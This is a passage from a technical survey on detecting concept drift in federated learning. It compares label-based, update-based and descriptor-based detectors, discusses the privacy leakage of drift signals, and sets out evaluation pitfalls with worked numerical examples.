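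On the seven artificial datasets other than 4CR, this version requested 13% to 35% of the labels. It had higher precision than DDM, which uses every label, on all seven, but lower recall on three. The second test can only remove false alarms, so if the first test misses a drift, the system never requests the labels that would reveal it.

The other version first tests each feature separately. On USENET1, a real data stream, it raised no alarms, and accuracy stayed at 57%, the same as without retraining. The version that monitors uncertainty detected all the drifts and reached 85% accuracy with 31% of the labels. Presumably the combination of features changed more clearly than any single feature.

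To detect real drift when the inputs stay the same, a system has to request labels without waiting for an alarm. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) developed CDSeer for this case in *Time to Retrain?*. It sorts the latest 1,000 inputs into clusters and asks an expert to label one example from each. It then spreads the labels to nearby inputs and trains a second model, the inspector, on the result. CDSeer reports drift if the inspector and the deployed model begin to disagree more often. The paper's pseudocode counts agreement as an error, so implementations should follow the formula in the text.

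CDSeer assumes that inputs in the same cluster usually share a label. Pham and colleagues tested it on three datasets with two real drifts each and no change in the inputs. They compared it with the Page-Hinkley test, which received every label. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Page-Hinkley precision | Page-Hinkley recall | CDSeer precision | CDSeer recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
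| Network routers | 100 | 50 | 71 | 100 |
| SEA | 100 | 100 | 62 | 80 |
| Sine | 100 | 50 | 48 | 80 |

CDSeer used only 0.6% of the labels, or fewer than 100 on each of the two artificial datasets, but about half its alarms on Sine were false. If each alarm triggers a full regrouping or makes every client download a new model, the extra work may outweigh the labeling saved.

Small drifts are especially easy to miss with so few labels. One drift in this version of SEA moves the boundary from 8 to 9, which relabels 8.5% of the points if the inputs are evenly spread. With ten labels per 1,000 inputs, the chance that none of the ten comes from the relabelled region is about 0.915^10, or 41%. Clustering doesn't help much, because the points are spread evenly and the boundary can run through a cluster, leaving one label to represent points on both sides.

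## Signals that need no validation data

When a client trains on new data, its weights change, its updates may point in a new direction, and its network represents the same inputs differently. A detector can measure these changes without holding back any examples. Most of these signals still depend on labels, because the client needs labels to train. A signal that uses only inputs needs no labels, but it can't detect a new labelling rule when the inputs stay the same.

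### Unusual updates at a client

Manias, Shaer and colleagues (2021), in *Concept Drift Detection in Federated Networked Systems*, detect drift from the updates that clients already compute for federated averaging. Each client first records its normal updates and later looks for departures from them:

1. During 100 rounds that are assumed to be free of drift, the client compresses each update by principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces thousands of weights with the few combinations that vary most. It stores the compressed updates.
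2. It divides them into two clusters by k-means and sends the server the distance between the cluster centres. The server computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of this distance over all clients.
3. Later, the client compresses its new updates in the same way. After every ten, it runs k-means on the old and new updates together and measures the distance again.
4. If the distance differs from μ by more than 3σ, the client reports drift and withholds its update.

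Manias and colleagues simulated ten roadside units that classify vehicles, using MNIST digits in place of vehicle types. Digits 0 to 5 formed one class and 6 to 9 the other. The drift moved one digit from the second class to the first, so this was real drift. The method identified every drifted client and no others in all four experiments, which had one, one, two and four drifted clients. Compression reduced the stored data by more than 99.7%.

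This is direct evidence that updates can reveal real drift, at least in a shallow network with two classes. It doesn't show that updates are more sensitive to drift than loss is. In three of the experiments, clients had all ten digits, so the drift relabelled roughly a tenth of their data. That would raise an accurate model's error by about 0.1, well above FedDrift's usual threshold of 0.04.

The method can miss drift if a client starts recording updates while they are still shrinking. Suppose each update is a single number, and a client's first 20 updates are 1.0 and the next 80 are 0.1 because training is converging. The cluster centres are 0.9 apart. A drift then produces ten updates of 0.5, five times the recent size. K-means groups them with the small updates, so the distance between the centres only falls to 0.86. If σ is 0.05, the client reports drift only when the distance changes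 by more than 0.15, so it misses this one. Starting to record after the updates have stopped shrinking is safer.

The three-standard-deviation threshold also raises more false alarms when μ and σ are estimated from few clients. If the distances are independent and normally distributed, the false alarm rate per client at each check is 0.3% when μ and σ are known exactly, but about 1.9% when they are estimated from only ten clients.

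Withholding a client's update protects the other clients if the update is faulty. But a client with a valid new concept then contributes to no model, so a system that regroups clients would have to send the update to a different group.

### Differences between clients' weights

The server can instead compare clients with one another. Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García (2026), in *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow*, propose this as a way to find shifted clients without access to their data. After local training, the server measures the distance between the weights of clients i and j:

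d_ij = ‖w_i − w_j‖ / (½(‖w_i‖ + ‖w_j‖)).

Dividing the distance between two clients' weight vectors by the vectors' average length makes the result independent of the overall scale of the weights. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5 and are 1.41 apart, so their normalized distance is 0.28. The server can exclude a client that is far from the others or group clients by distance.

Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García define "client drift" as the difference between one client's distribution and the combined distribution of all the other clients in the same round. The measure therefore misses drift that reaches every client at once. When drift is staggered, it can also single out the wrong clients. For example, once seven of ten clients have moved to a new concept, the three whose data hasn't changed look unusual. The server could avoid this by also comparing each client's weights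 with that client's earlier weights.

The measure was tested on artificial cancer records divided among ten clients, one per country, with about 5,000 records each. No client stood out. The data never changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method detects drift or what threshold would work. The user has to choose the threshold.

A fixed threshold would be hard to transfer between networks. A label swap might mainly affect the last layer, which contributes little to the total length of the weight vector in a large network. If the vector has length 50 and the swap moves it by 1, the distance is only about 0.02.

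Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) point out in *FLUX* that networks with different weights can compute the same function. For instance, reordering the hidden neurons changes the weight vector but not the predictions. Comparing weights is therefore more reliable if all clients start each round from the same model, as they do in federated averaging.

### Changes between successive updates

A server or client can also look for drift by comparing updates from successive rounds. Papers often call these updates gradients, although each one usually combines many gradient steps.

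Cosine similarity compares the directions of two updates A and B, as in Sattler and colleagues' method for grouping clients. Central moment discrepancy (CMD) compares how the numbers in them are distributed:

CMD(A, B) = |mean(A) − mean(B)| + Σ_k |C_k(A) − C_k(B)|, for k = 2 to 5.

Here C_k(A) is the average of (a − mean(A))^k over the entries a of A. C_2 is the variance, and the higher moments describe features such as asymmetry and heavy tails.

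Suppose the last update was (0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3). The table compares it with four possible next updates.

| Next update | What changed | Cosine similarity | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3) | nothing | 1 | 0 |
| (0.15, 0.05, −0.05, −0.15) | half the size | 1 | 0.041 |
| (0.1, 0.3, −0.3, −0.1) | different weights move most | 0.6 | 0 |
| (−0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3) | direction reversed | −1 | 0 |

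Cosine similarity does not account for size. CMD does not account for which weight each number belongs to, so it can miss even a complete reversal. Using both covers more kinds of change but makes false alarms more likely.

### Inferring a shift at another client

Brunner and Montuoro's study of competing manufacturers is the most detailed comparison of such signals with validation loss. In their scenario, one client follows the training protocol but tries to find out whether another client's data has changed. It can't see that data, so it watches how the shared model changes. It considers three kinds of information:

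- the model's weights
- its internal representations, meaning the outputs of its layers on the watching client's own fixed data
- the gradients, approximated by the difference between the shared weights in successive rounds

The client first tries to remove its own contribution. If n clients have equal amounts of data, the average of the other clients' weights is

(n · w_shared − w_own) / (n − 1).

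With two clients, this formula recovers the other client's weights exactly. If the shared weight is 1.5 and the watching client sent 1, the other must have sent 2. With more clients, it gives only an average of the other clients' weights.

The watching client then compares successive rounds by cosine similarity, CMD or the Procrustes distance, which Brunner and Montuoro compute from the direct difference between two vectors. It extends the recent trend in a straight line and checks how far the new value departs from it. If the cosine similarity was 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76 in the last three rounds, the expected value is 0.74, so a measured value of 0.60 departs from the trend by 0.14.

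The first experiment used a single model trained on 6,700 MNIST images. At epoch 11 of 20, the ratio of even to odd digits changed from about 50:50 to 80:20. The validation loss showed no sign of the change, but the weights, representations and gradients all did, with the weights less sensitive than the other two. Later layers generally reacted more than earlier ones, but not enough to justify monitoring only the later layers.

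The federated experiments also used Fashion-MNIST and Census, a set of personal records with two classes. The experiments all changed only the label frequencies. The first series had two clients, one of which underwent shifts of increasing size. The second had 2, 3, 5 or 10 clients and a fixed shift.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Round in which the shift occurred | 11 | 21 | 51 |
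| Examples per client with 2 clients | 6,700 | 6,700 | 3,900 |
| Examples per client with 10 clients | 1,300 | 1,300 | 800 |
| Label ratio after the shift in the second series | 70:30 | 70:30 | 60:40, relative to the original ratio |
| Signal shown in the first series | gradients, CMD | gradients, cosine similarity | representations, CMD |
| Signal shown in the second series | gradients, cosine similarity | gradients, cosine similarity | representations, CMD |

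On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, only severe shifts noticeably affected the validation loss, whereas even fairly subtle ones disturbed the gradient trend. But the size of the disturbance did not reliably indicate the size of the shift, since subtle shifts sometimes disturbed the trend more than severe ones. On Census, the representations departed from their trend roughly in proportion to the shift. They were consistently more sensitive than the validation loss, although the loss also reacted to subtle shifts.

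Shifts remained visible in the test with ten clients, but three of the ten shifted. The shift was most diluted in the test with five clients, where only one shifted and contributed a fifth of the data. Brunner and Montuoro don't expect the method to work with thousands of clients.

The best signal differed between datasets, which makes it hard to choose one in advance. Watching all nine combinations of the three kinds of information and three measures would give at least one false alarm in 37% of rounds, if each had a 5% false-alarm rate and they were independent. The experiments measure departures from the trend but don't include an alarm threshold or its error rate.

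Brunner and Montuoro leave out real drift, in which the labelling rule changes. Their results show that gradients and representations can reveal label shifts that validation loss misses, but not that gradients can replace loss for detecting real drift.

Even for label shift, these signals are most useful to an outsider such as the server, since the affected client can count its own labels. The server can look for the shift in the client's updates without asking for label histograms, but updates are a noisier signal.

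### Changes in the network's internal outputs

In Zhong, Bao and colleagues' *SacFL* (2025), each client looks for drift in its own data by measuring how much one pass of training changes the network's internal outputs. The method divides the network into a decoder, which in the experiments is the last layer, and an encoder, which is everything before it. The client runs a sample of current data through the encoder, trains for one epoch, and runs the same sample through the encoder again. It then calculates

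Diff = Σ_i Σ_j |E_after(x_i)_j − E_before(x_i)_j|,

where E(x_i)_j is the encoder's jth output for input x_i. If the model already fits the data, one more epoch should change little. A large difference suggests that the data is new.

Zhong and colleagues describe the detector as label-free, but only the comparison itself works from inputs alone. The training in between uses labels, which could make the signal respond to a new labelling rule even when the inputs stay the same. A client without labels therefore can't use the detector.

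They set the threshold for each dataset after seeing how far the signal rose when new classes arrived. It rose from almost 0 to over 20,000 on Fashion-MNIST, from almost 0 to over 600 on CIFAR-10, and from about 5,000 to over 15,000 on THUCNews, a collection of Chinese news articles. The thresholds were 20,000, 600 and 15,000 respectively. Because they chose the thresholds using the same changes the thresholds were meant to detect, the results don't show how well those thresholds would work on other changes.

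The numbers differ so much partly because the formula sums over all examples and outputs. If the outputs for an average example change by 1.5 in total, the signal is 75 with 50 examples and 750 with 500. Dividing by the number of examples and outputs would remove this dependence, but different networks would still have outputs on different scales.

When a client in SacFL detects a change, it stores its old decoder and starts a new one. It keeps training the shared encoder, so it doesn't need to store a complete model for each earlier task. In experiments with 50 clients, SacFL worked especially well when new classes arrived many times. With CIFAR-100 divided into 20 tasks, it ended with 43% average accuracy, compared with 6% or less for the other methods.

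The evidence for other kinds of drift is weaker. When Zhong and colleagues added two types of noise to CIFAR-10 images, SacFL ended at 80% accuracy and federated averaging at 79%. This small difference gives little indication of how reliably the detector recognised the change.

SacFL's second test could misclassify real drift as an attack. The server combines a client's new encoder with stored decoders and measures how much accuracy falls on public data resembling the old tasks. If the average fall exceeds 40%, the server treats the new data as malicious. In the experiments, deliberately flipped labels caused falls of 65% on CIFAR-10 and 45% on Fashion-MNIST. Harmless new classes caused a fall of 39% on CIFAR-10, just below the threshold, and 11% on Fashion-MNIST.

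The margin on CIFAR-10 was one percentage point. More importantly, a hospital that legitimately adopts a new diagnostic rule may produce the same kind of update as an attacker who flips labels. SacFL would then limit how far the encoder can change and switch to an averaging method that resists unusual updates, which would slow the adaptation the hospital needs.

### Matching clients by descriptions of their data

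Another approach is to summarise the client's data directly, which FLUX does in more detail than a label histogram. The client passes its inputs through a shared encoder and compresses each output to ten numbers. It then calculates the mean and spread of each of the ten numbers, both over all its data and within each class.

The resulting descriptor has 2 × 10 × (10 + 1) = 220 numbers with ten classes and 2,020 with 100 classes. In the experiments, the descriptor was at most 0.35% of the model's size. The server groups similar descriptors with a version of DBSCAN that estimates the number of groups and the distance at which to join clients, but still needs a scaling factor for each dataset. A client that fits no group gets a group of its own.

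A simplified example shows what the different parts of a descriptor can reveal. Suppose each input is a single number and two labels, 1 and 2, are equally common. Inputs with label 1 have an average of −1, and those with label 2 have an average of +1.

| Situation | Mean of all inputs | Mean of inputs labelled 1 | Mean of inputs labelled 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drift | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| The two labels are swapped | 0 | 1 | −1 |
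| Every input rises by 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% of examples have label 1 | −0.8 | −1 | 1 |

The three drifts change the descriptor in different ways. A change only in the class means suggests that the labelling rule has changed. A change in every mean suggests a change in the inputs, and a change only in the overall mean suggests label shift. FLUX compares whole descriptors, so it doesn't use this distinction. As with FedDAA's matrices, a changed camera image can therefore look like a changed labelling rule.

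A client without labels has only the first 20 numbers, and the server assigns it to the group with the nearest average. In the table, such a client can detect the second and third drifts but not the swap. Fenoglio and colleagues state this limitation.

When only the inputs or label frequencies differ, the shorter descriptor can work well. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, FLUX achieved an area under the ROC curve of 79.4 (100 is perfect, 50 is chance) when given each client's correct group, and 78.6 when it assigned groups from inputs alone. The best competing method without group information scored 64.0.

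The averages on MNIST are harder to compare. FLUX reached 92.5% accuracy with the correct groups and 94.0% without them. Federated averaging also rose, from 80.9% to 85.6%, although it has only one model and no groups. The second average must therefore cover an easier set of cases, probably without conflicting labels.

FLUX groups clients once and doesn't respond to later drift. Fenoglio and colleagues suggest repeating the grouping when some clients' data changes, but a system would need a way to decide when to regroup.

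### Profile mapping in every round

Feroma, Li and colleagues' 2026 profile-mapping method, avoids this decision by matching clients again in every round. Several members of this team also worked on FLUX, but a different team developed Fielding. Feroma's profiles have the same structure as FLUX's descriptors, with random noise added for privacy.

At the start of a round, each client sends a new profile. The server compares it with all the profiles from the previous round and gives client j's previous model the weight

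w_j = exp(−D_j) / Σ_i exp(−D_i),

where D_j is the distance between the two profiles. It can discard weights below a threshold τ and rescale the rest to add up to 1. The client then starts from the weighted average of the remaining models.

If the distances to three profiles are 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0, the weights are 0.51, 0.46 and 0.03. With τ = 0.1, the server drops the third model and averages the first two with weights of 0.52 and 0.48. If the client's data changes, its profile moves and the client automatically receives different models, without an alarm or a fixed set of groups.

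The right threshold τ depends on how many clients take part. If 100 clients are divided equally among four concepts, each of the 25 matching models can have a weight of at most 0.04. With τ = 0.1, the server would discard them all and fall back to averaging every model. The server should use a lower τ as the number of clients grows, or apply a threshold to the distances instead.

Li and colleagues tested Feroma over 20 rounds, with data that changed every one, two or four rounds. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Office-Home contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles.

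| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CheXpert | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 71.8 | 33.0 | 59.1 | 41.0 |
| CFL | 76.6 | 33.9 | 62.3 | 34.8 |
| FedDrift | 57.0 | 29.2 | 72.3 | 42.1 |
| Feroma | 90.7 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 42.4 |

Feroma has a large lead on MNIST and CIFAR-10 because the artificial drifts are frequent enough to favour it. FedDrift takes time to train and merge new models, and here it had at most four rounds to do so. On CheXpert and Office-Home, where Li and colleagues kept the natural differences in the data, FedDrift was almost as accurate as Feroma. Feroma still has a practical advantage, because it sends each client one model and adds less than 0.4% to the data transferred.

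Feroma also requires labels during training. A new client without labels can send only the input part of its profile, and the server gives it the model that matches it most closely. If labelling rules differ, Li and colleagues ask the client for 20 labelled examples per class and use them only to choose a model.

On MNIST with conflicting labels, this gave 78% to 85% accuracy, compared with 88% to 90% when the server knew the right model. On CIFAR-100, in the hardest case, accuracy fell from 32% to 16%. Twenty examples from each of 100 classes is also 2,000 labels, more than many clients could provide.

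Feroma keeps only the previous round's models. If no client had a concept in that round, that concept's model is lost, even if the concept returns later. Li and colleagues suggest storing some older models, which would make Feroma better suited to seasonal data. Profiles depend on the encoder, and an encoder with little training may not separate different kinds of data, so Feroma can use ordinary federated averaging in the first rounds.

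In the comparison below, "training labels" means that the client needs labels for its current data but no separate validation set.

| Signal | Who computes it and from what | Labels | Drift it can reveal | Extra cost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed updates, Manias and colleagues | client, from its updates | training labels | real drift in tests; other kinds if they change the updates | PCA and k-means; little storage | 3σ from the normal mean |
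| Distance between weights, Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García | server, from all clients' weights | training labels | a client that differs from the others; not tested on drift | one comparison per pair of clients | chosen by the user |
| Trends in gradients or representations, Brunner and Montuoro | another client, from the shared model | none at the watching client | label shift in tests | comparisons between rounds; own inputs for representations | none given; departure from a trend |
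| Encoder outputs, Zhong and colleagues | client, from current data before and after training | training labels | new classes in tests; other kinds if training changes the encoder | two extra passes over a sample | set by hand for each dataset |
| Full descriptor or profile, Fenoglio and colleagues and Li and colleagues | client sends it; server compares | training labels | all three kinds, if the encoder is informative | a few hundred or thousand numbers | distance between groups, or minimum weight τ |
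| Input part of the descriptor | client sends it; server compares | none | changes in P(x), including those caused by label shift | 20 numbers in the experiments | nearest match |

### What a sensitive signal gives away

The signals a server uses to regroup clients can also reveal what has changed at a client. Brunner and Montuoro treat drift detection itself as a breach of privacy. A competitor that notices through the shared model that a manufacturer's defect rate has changed could time its own product launch accordingly. It may learn something useful even if it can't tell which company has changed.

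An attacker may be able to learn more than the timing. *Whispers of Data* (2025) describes attacks that infer a client's label frequencies from its gradients or from changes in the last layer. In the paper's own attack, the attacker simulates clients with different label frequencies and learns to infer those frequencies from how well the clients' models perform on each label over time. Repeating such an attack could show how a company's defect rate changes.

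Keeping the signal away from the server doesn't prevent attacks by clients. *Robust Federated Learning Mitigates Client-side Training Data Distribution Inference Attacks* (2024) notes that attacks by a client are more feasible than attacks by the server, because a client already takes part in training and doesn't have to break into anything. Encryption can stop the server from reading individual updates, but every client still receives a usable model.

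Regrouping can itself reveal that a client's data has changed. When a drifted client leaves a group, that group's model loses its influence, and the remaining clients may detect the sudden difference. Members of the group it joins may also detect its arrival. In a group of two, the remaining client can be certain that the other has left. Larger groups and gradual membership changes would make these moves harder to detect, but would also slow adaptation.

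Robust averaging, which limits the effect of unusual updates, is one possible defence. It could hide part of a drifted client's change, but it would also keep the shared model from learning that change. It wouldn't filter out Brunner and Montuoro's attacker, who sends normal updates. Brunner and Montuoro warn that such methods slow training and treat clients unequally, which may be unacceptable in a commercial contract.

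Adding noise has a similar trade-off, and it may not protect the information a client wants to keep private. Feroma's noise is meant to hide single examples, not the overall distribution, which the server needs for matching. For a client with 300 examples, a statistic with a range of 10, and a privacy parameter of ε = 10, the noise has a scale of 10 / (300 × 10) ≈ 0.003. If a new product moves the statistic by 0.1, the change is 30 times the scale of the noise.

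Feroma also protects individual examples less than stated. It sets the noise separately for each number in a client's profile, but one example affects at least 40 of these numbers, 20 for all the data and 20 for its class. The standard calculation therefore gives a guarantee of ε = 400 or more for the whole profile, which is almost no protection. Clients also send the smallest and largest encoder outputs without noise. A proper guarantee would require much more noise, and accuracy already falls noticeably at what Feroma calculates as ε = 1. On MNIST with strongly differing inputs, it drops from 86% to 58%.

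Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García combine drift detection with privacy measures, but they assume that clients can trust the server. Each client first makes its records less identifiable, for example by replacing ages with ten-year ranges. The server then sees each client's exact weights, checks them for drift, and adds noise before it sends out the shared model. Clients whose records are easier to identify get more noise.

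This arrangement keeps raw data away from the server and limits what other clients can learn, but it doesn't hide a business change from the server. If the server isn't trusted, the clients would have to encrypt their weights, and the server would need a way to compare the weights without decrypting them. Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García leave encryption to future work.

The noise in their experiment was also too weak to hide a large change from a well-informed client. Its standard deviation for each weight was a twentieth of the largest contribution one client could make to the average, so an attacker who knew the direction of a change that large could recognise it at 20 standard deviations. Yet with about 17,000 weights, the noise added up and raised the model's average error from 0.58 to 0.85. Personalised noise gave an error of 0.84, a difference much smaller than the variation between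 runs.

Competing companies have to agree on who may see a drift signal before they choose which signal to use. A client can run SacFL's test locally, but if it then asks for a new group, whoever runs the server can tell that something has changed. Having every client send a summary on fixed dates would hide the change from anyone who sees only when the reports arrive, but not from anyone who can read them on the server.

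### Thresholds, noise and missing comparisons

It is still unclear how to set a threshold that remains valid as training converges. Suppose each update consists of a useful part, which moves the model towards a better fit, and random noise. In a large network, noise from different rounds is nearly perpendicular, so the cosine similarity of successive updates is about

s² / (s² + r²),

where s is the length of the useful part and r the length of the noise. When they are equally long, the similarity is 0.5. When the useful part has shrunk to a third of the noise, the similarity is 0.1. It has fallen by 0.4 without any drift.

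A real drift at this late stage could lower the similarity only slightly and then raise it. Suppose the drift gives the updates a new useful part, equal in length to the noise and perpendicular to the old useful part. Comparing the last update before the drift with the first one after it gives a similarity of 0, only slightly below 0.1. The next comparison is between two updates towards the new concept, and the similarity rises to 0.5. A detector that looks only for a fall could therefore miss the drift.

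Comparing each value with its recent trend, as Brunner and Montuoro do, accounts for gradual convergence, but the trend is uncertain. If random variation between rounds has a standard deviation of 0.03, the next value's departure from a line fitted to the last three values has a standard deviation of 0.055. With ten values, it is 0.036. The departure of 0.14 in the earlier example would be 2.5 standard deviations with three values and 3.9 with ten. A longer history reduces the noise, but a straight line fits it poorly if the signal is levelling off.

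Ordinary variation is likely to be larger in a system with many clients. If the server picks different clients in each round, successive updates differ partly because they come from different people's data. The experiments by Manias and colleagues and by Brunner and Montuoro had at most ten clients and don't test this. A server could compare each client only with its own earlier updates, but a phone that trains once every 50 rounds provides few updates to compare, and the shared model will have changed between them.

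The most important missing evidence is a direct comparison of these signals with loss under real drift, meaning a change in the labelling rule. Manias and colleagues tested such a change but didn't compare their signal with loss. Brunner and Montuoro made that comparison but excluded changes in the labelling rule. Li and colleagues included conflicting labels but compared the final accuracy of complete systems, which also depends on how each system trains and combines its models. These experiments give no reason for a client with fresh labels to stop measuring loss on them before training.

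## Testing a detector and a regrouping method

Most papers evaluate a system for handling drift by its average accuracy. That figure depends on whether clients detect their drift, whether the server puts them in suitable groups, and how well each group trains its model, so a high average doesn't show that all three worked. On the two-concept SEA data, IFCA had the highest accuracy in the comparison by Jothimurugesan and colleagues, although it kept all clients in one group throughout.

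### Measuring detection, grouping and accuracy separately

To measure detection, a tester has to know when each client's data changed. The tester can then count detected drifts, missed drifts and false alarms, and measure the delay between each detected drift and its alarm. Delays need a common unit, such as examples or hours, because detectors check for drift on different schedules. RDS-Detect's average delay was 1.9 rounds, a client in FedDrift can report drift only once per time step, and DDM can raise an alarm after any example. An average delay leaves out missed drifts, so a detector that catches only the most obvious ones can look fast. A median over all drifts, with missed ones counted as the longest delays, avoids this.

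A regrouping method may put clients with different concepts in the same group, or split clients with the same concept into separate groups, each with less data. Counting pairs of clients distinguishes these mistakes. For example, if six of ten clients have the old concept and four have the new one, 15 + 6 = 21 pairs share a concept. If the server splits the four into two groups of two, every pair within a group shares a concept, but four of the 21 matching pairs are separated. If the server instead leaves one of the four in the old group, 24 pairs share a group, but only 18 of them share a concept. The number of groups is correct in this second case, so counting surplus groups would not reveal the mistake.

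Accuracy should be measured on each client's own new data, with the model that client would actually use. Besides the average, it helps to report the accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients and how long clients whose data has drifted take to come within one percentage point of the oracle's accuracy.

The tester can separate the accuracy lost to detection errors from the accuracy lost to grouping errors by running the system again with the true time of every drift. Suppose the full system reaches 88% accuracy, the version with true drift times reaches 92%, and the oracle, which is also given the true groups, reaches 94%. Faulty detection then lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points and faulty grouping by 2.

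### Leaving out the steps at which drift occurs

Jothimurugesan and colleagues train models on one time step's data and test them on the next. If a client drifts in between, it is tested on a concept it has had no chance to adapt to. Even the oracle is given only the concept of the data it trained on. They leave these tests out of the main results for this reason, and also because a client in the wrong group may happen to have the right model for its next concept.

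The choice makes a large difference on MNIST-4. The first two columns of figures below come from the paper, and the last is calculated from them.

| Method | Without drift steps | With drift steps | Just after a drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no response to drift | 82.95% | 81.59% | about 78% |
| FedDrift-Eager | 90.69% | 83.99% | about 68% |
| FedDrift | 93.80% | 85.44% | about 65% |
| Oracle | 94.30% | 85.81% | about 65% |

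If a share f of all tests comes just after a drift, then

overall accuracy = (1 − f) · settled accuracy + f · accuracy just after a drift.

The share of tests that come just after a drift, f, can be estimated from the experiment in which each concept contains only two digits. That experiment has the same drift pattern, and the oracle gets almost nothing right just after a drift. Including those tests lowers the oracle's accuracy from 99.65% to 70.75%, a relative drop of 29%, so f is about 0.29.

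Both ways of reporting are legitimate. The 93.80% measures how well FedDrift serves clients that have had at least one time step to adapt, which is the fairer test of regrouping, while the 85.44% measures how well it serves clients over the whole stream. FedDrift's lead over the single model is 10.9 points on the first measure and 3.9 on the second. Just after a drift, a model specialised in the old concept does worse than one that has already learned something about the new concept from other clients.

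The oracle's accuracy is therefore not an upper limit when drift steps are included. In the experiment with two digits per concept, including them lowers FedDrift's accuracy from 99.56% to 70.69%, while Adaptive-FedAvg, which uses a single model, drops only from 96.74% to 89.44%.

Someone choosing a system can put the expected frequency of drift into the formula. If the accuracies in the table stayed the same, FedDrift would beat the single model on MNIST-4 when fewer than about 45% of tests came just after a drift. With two digits per concept, Adaptive-FedAvg would beat FedDrift when that share exceeded about 4%.

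The drifts in the satellite images are gradual and their exact times are unknown, so the paper reports the same accuracy with and without drift steps. FedDrift's 64.8% on these images therefore includes every time step, while the 93.8% beside it in the main results excludes the drift steps.

### Tuning, prior knowledge and choice of data

Jothimurugesan and colleagues chose the threshold δ that gave each method its highest accuracy on the test stream. A real system couldn't do this without knowing future drifts in advance. With δ fixed at 0.04, FedDrift loses a point or less of accuracy. That loss is small compared with its lead of nearly 11 points over the best earlier method on MNIST-4, but it could erase FedDrift's half-point lead over FedDrift-Eager on SEA-4.

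The best score among several settings is also partly due to luck. If ten thresholds are equally good and their measured accuracies vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best will look about 0.8 points better than average. Tuning δ for accuracy on data without drift, as in the FedCCFA experiments, can leave it too high. Such data is better used to measure false alarms and find the lowest threshold that keeps them acceptable.

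Some methods receive the true number of concepts in advance, as IFCA did in the comparison with FedDrift. If such a method performs best, the tester should repeat the run with a wrong number.

Many experiments also assume that every client is always online. When Peng and Tang reduced the share of clients training in each round of FedDAA from 100% to 20%, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 67.6% to 65.6%. But FedDAA's grouping still uses a summary from every client at each time step, so this result is only weak evidence of how the method performs when some clients are offline during regrouping.

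A tester who creates drift by swapping labels knows every drift and the correct group for every client. However, this drift is unusually tidy, because a client's whole labelling rule changes at once and clients with the same concept have nearly interchangeable data. Natural data is more realistic, but its concepts are unknown, so the tester cannot count missed drifts or wrongly grouped clients.

Li and colleagues instead measure how much the label histograms differ within each group. This measure favours Fielding, which groups clients by the same histograms, and it can't reveal a group whose members label the same inputs differently. A useful compromise is to take data from real clients and introduce a known change at a known time. The clients then keep their natural differences, and the tester knows the correct answer.

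Papers should also state how large the drifts were. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, a drift moved the average client's histogram by 0.14 on the two video datasets, 0.30 on FMoW and 1.18 on Open Images, out of a possible 2. Fielding's gain over a single model was largest on Open Images and second largest on FMoW, so the size of the drifts probably explains part of the difference in its gains.

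### Why gains from different papers cannot be ranked

FedDrift's own record shows how much depends on the test. Four research teams compared it with federated averaging:

| Test | Conditions | FedDrift's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| FedDrift paper, MNIST-4 | 10 clients, pairs of labels swapped, drift steps left out | +10.9 |
| FedDAA paper, CIFAR-10 | 60 clients, nearly all classes relabelled, images rotated | +23.0 |
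| FedCCFA paper, CIFAR-10 | 20 clients with uneven labels, pairs of labels swapped once | −12.8 |
| Feroma paper, MNIST | data changes every one, two or four rounds | −14.8 |

On CIFAR-10, FedDAA beat FedDrift by 7.8 points in one of these papers, and FedCCFA beat FedDrift by 28.8 points in another. These results don't show that FedCCFA is better than FedDAA, because the two tests used different networks, drifts, numbers of clients and settings for FedDrift. FedDrift was far ahead of federated averaging in the first test but behind it in the second.

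Using the same dataset doesn't make two results comparable. On FMoW, FedDrift's 64.8% comes from five clients, the ten most common classes and a network already trained on ImageNet, while Fielding's 52.4% comes from a different version of the dataset with 302 clients. Ranking the two methods requires running them on the same stream, with the same network and equal tuning effort.

### Lightweight detectors on small computers

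The 2026 master's thesis by Forsman and Jakobson, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, reports detection and grouping separately. They simulated 9 to 15 clients on three Raspberry Pi 5 computers and compared nine detectors. Each client handles one example at a time:

1. The client predicts the example's label and tells its detector whether the prediction was right.
2. If there is no alarm, the client trains on the example. Every 300 to 600 examples, depending on the experiment, the clients in a group average their models.
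3. After an alarm, the client trains a new model and waits until its error rate has settled.
4. The client then scores every group's model on recent examples. It joins the best group if that model's error is below a limit based on the new model's own error. Otherwise it starts a new group.

Four of the five experiments included recurring drifts or more than two concepts. The table shows how four of the detectors performed in those experiments. EDDM tracks the distance between errors, HDDM-A compares earlier and recent error rates, and MDDM-G compares recent accuracy with its best past value. Each cell gives the number of drifts found, then the number of false alarms.

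| Detector | Labels reversed suddenly, 45 drifts | Labels reversed gradually, 45 drifts | Circle moves, 45 drifts | Four concepts mixed, 55 drifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 43, 0 | 45, 1 | 13, 17 | 50, 6 |
| EDDM | 42, 22 | 29, 16 | 19, 37 | 38, 15 |
| HDDM-A | 44, 2 | 45, 1 | 0, 0 | 55, 1 |
| MDDM-G | 45, 0 | 45, 0 | 0, 0 | 55, 27 |

HDDM-A took an average of 21 examples to detect a sudden reversal and 102 to detect a gradual one. If a group averages its models every 300 examples, the 102-example delay gives a drifted client roughly a one-in-three chance of contributing to its old group's model before the alarm.

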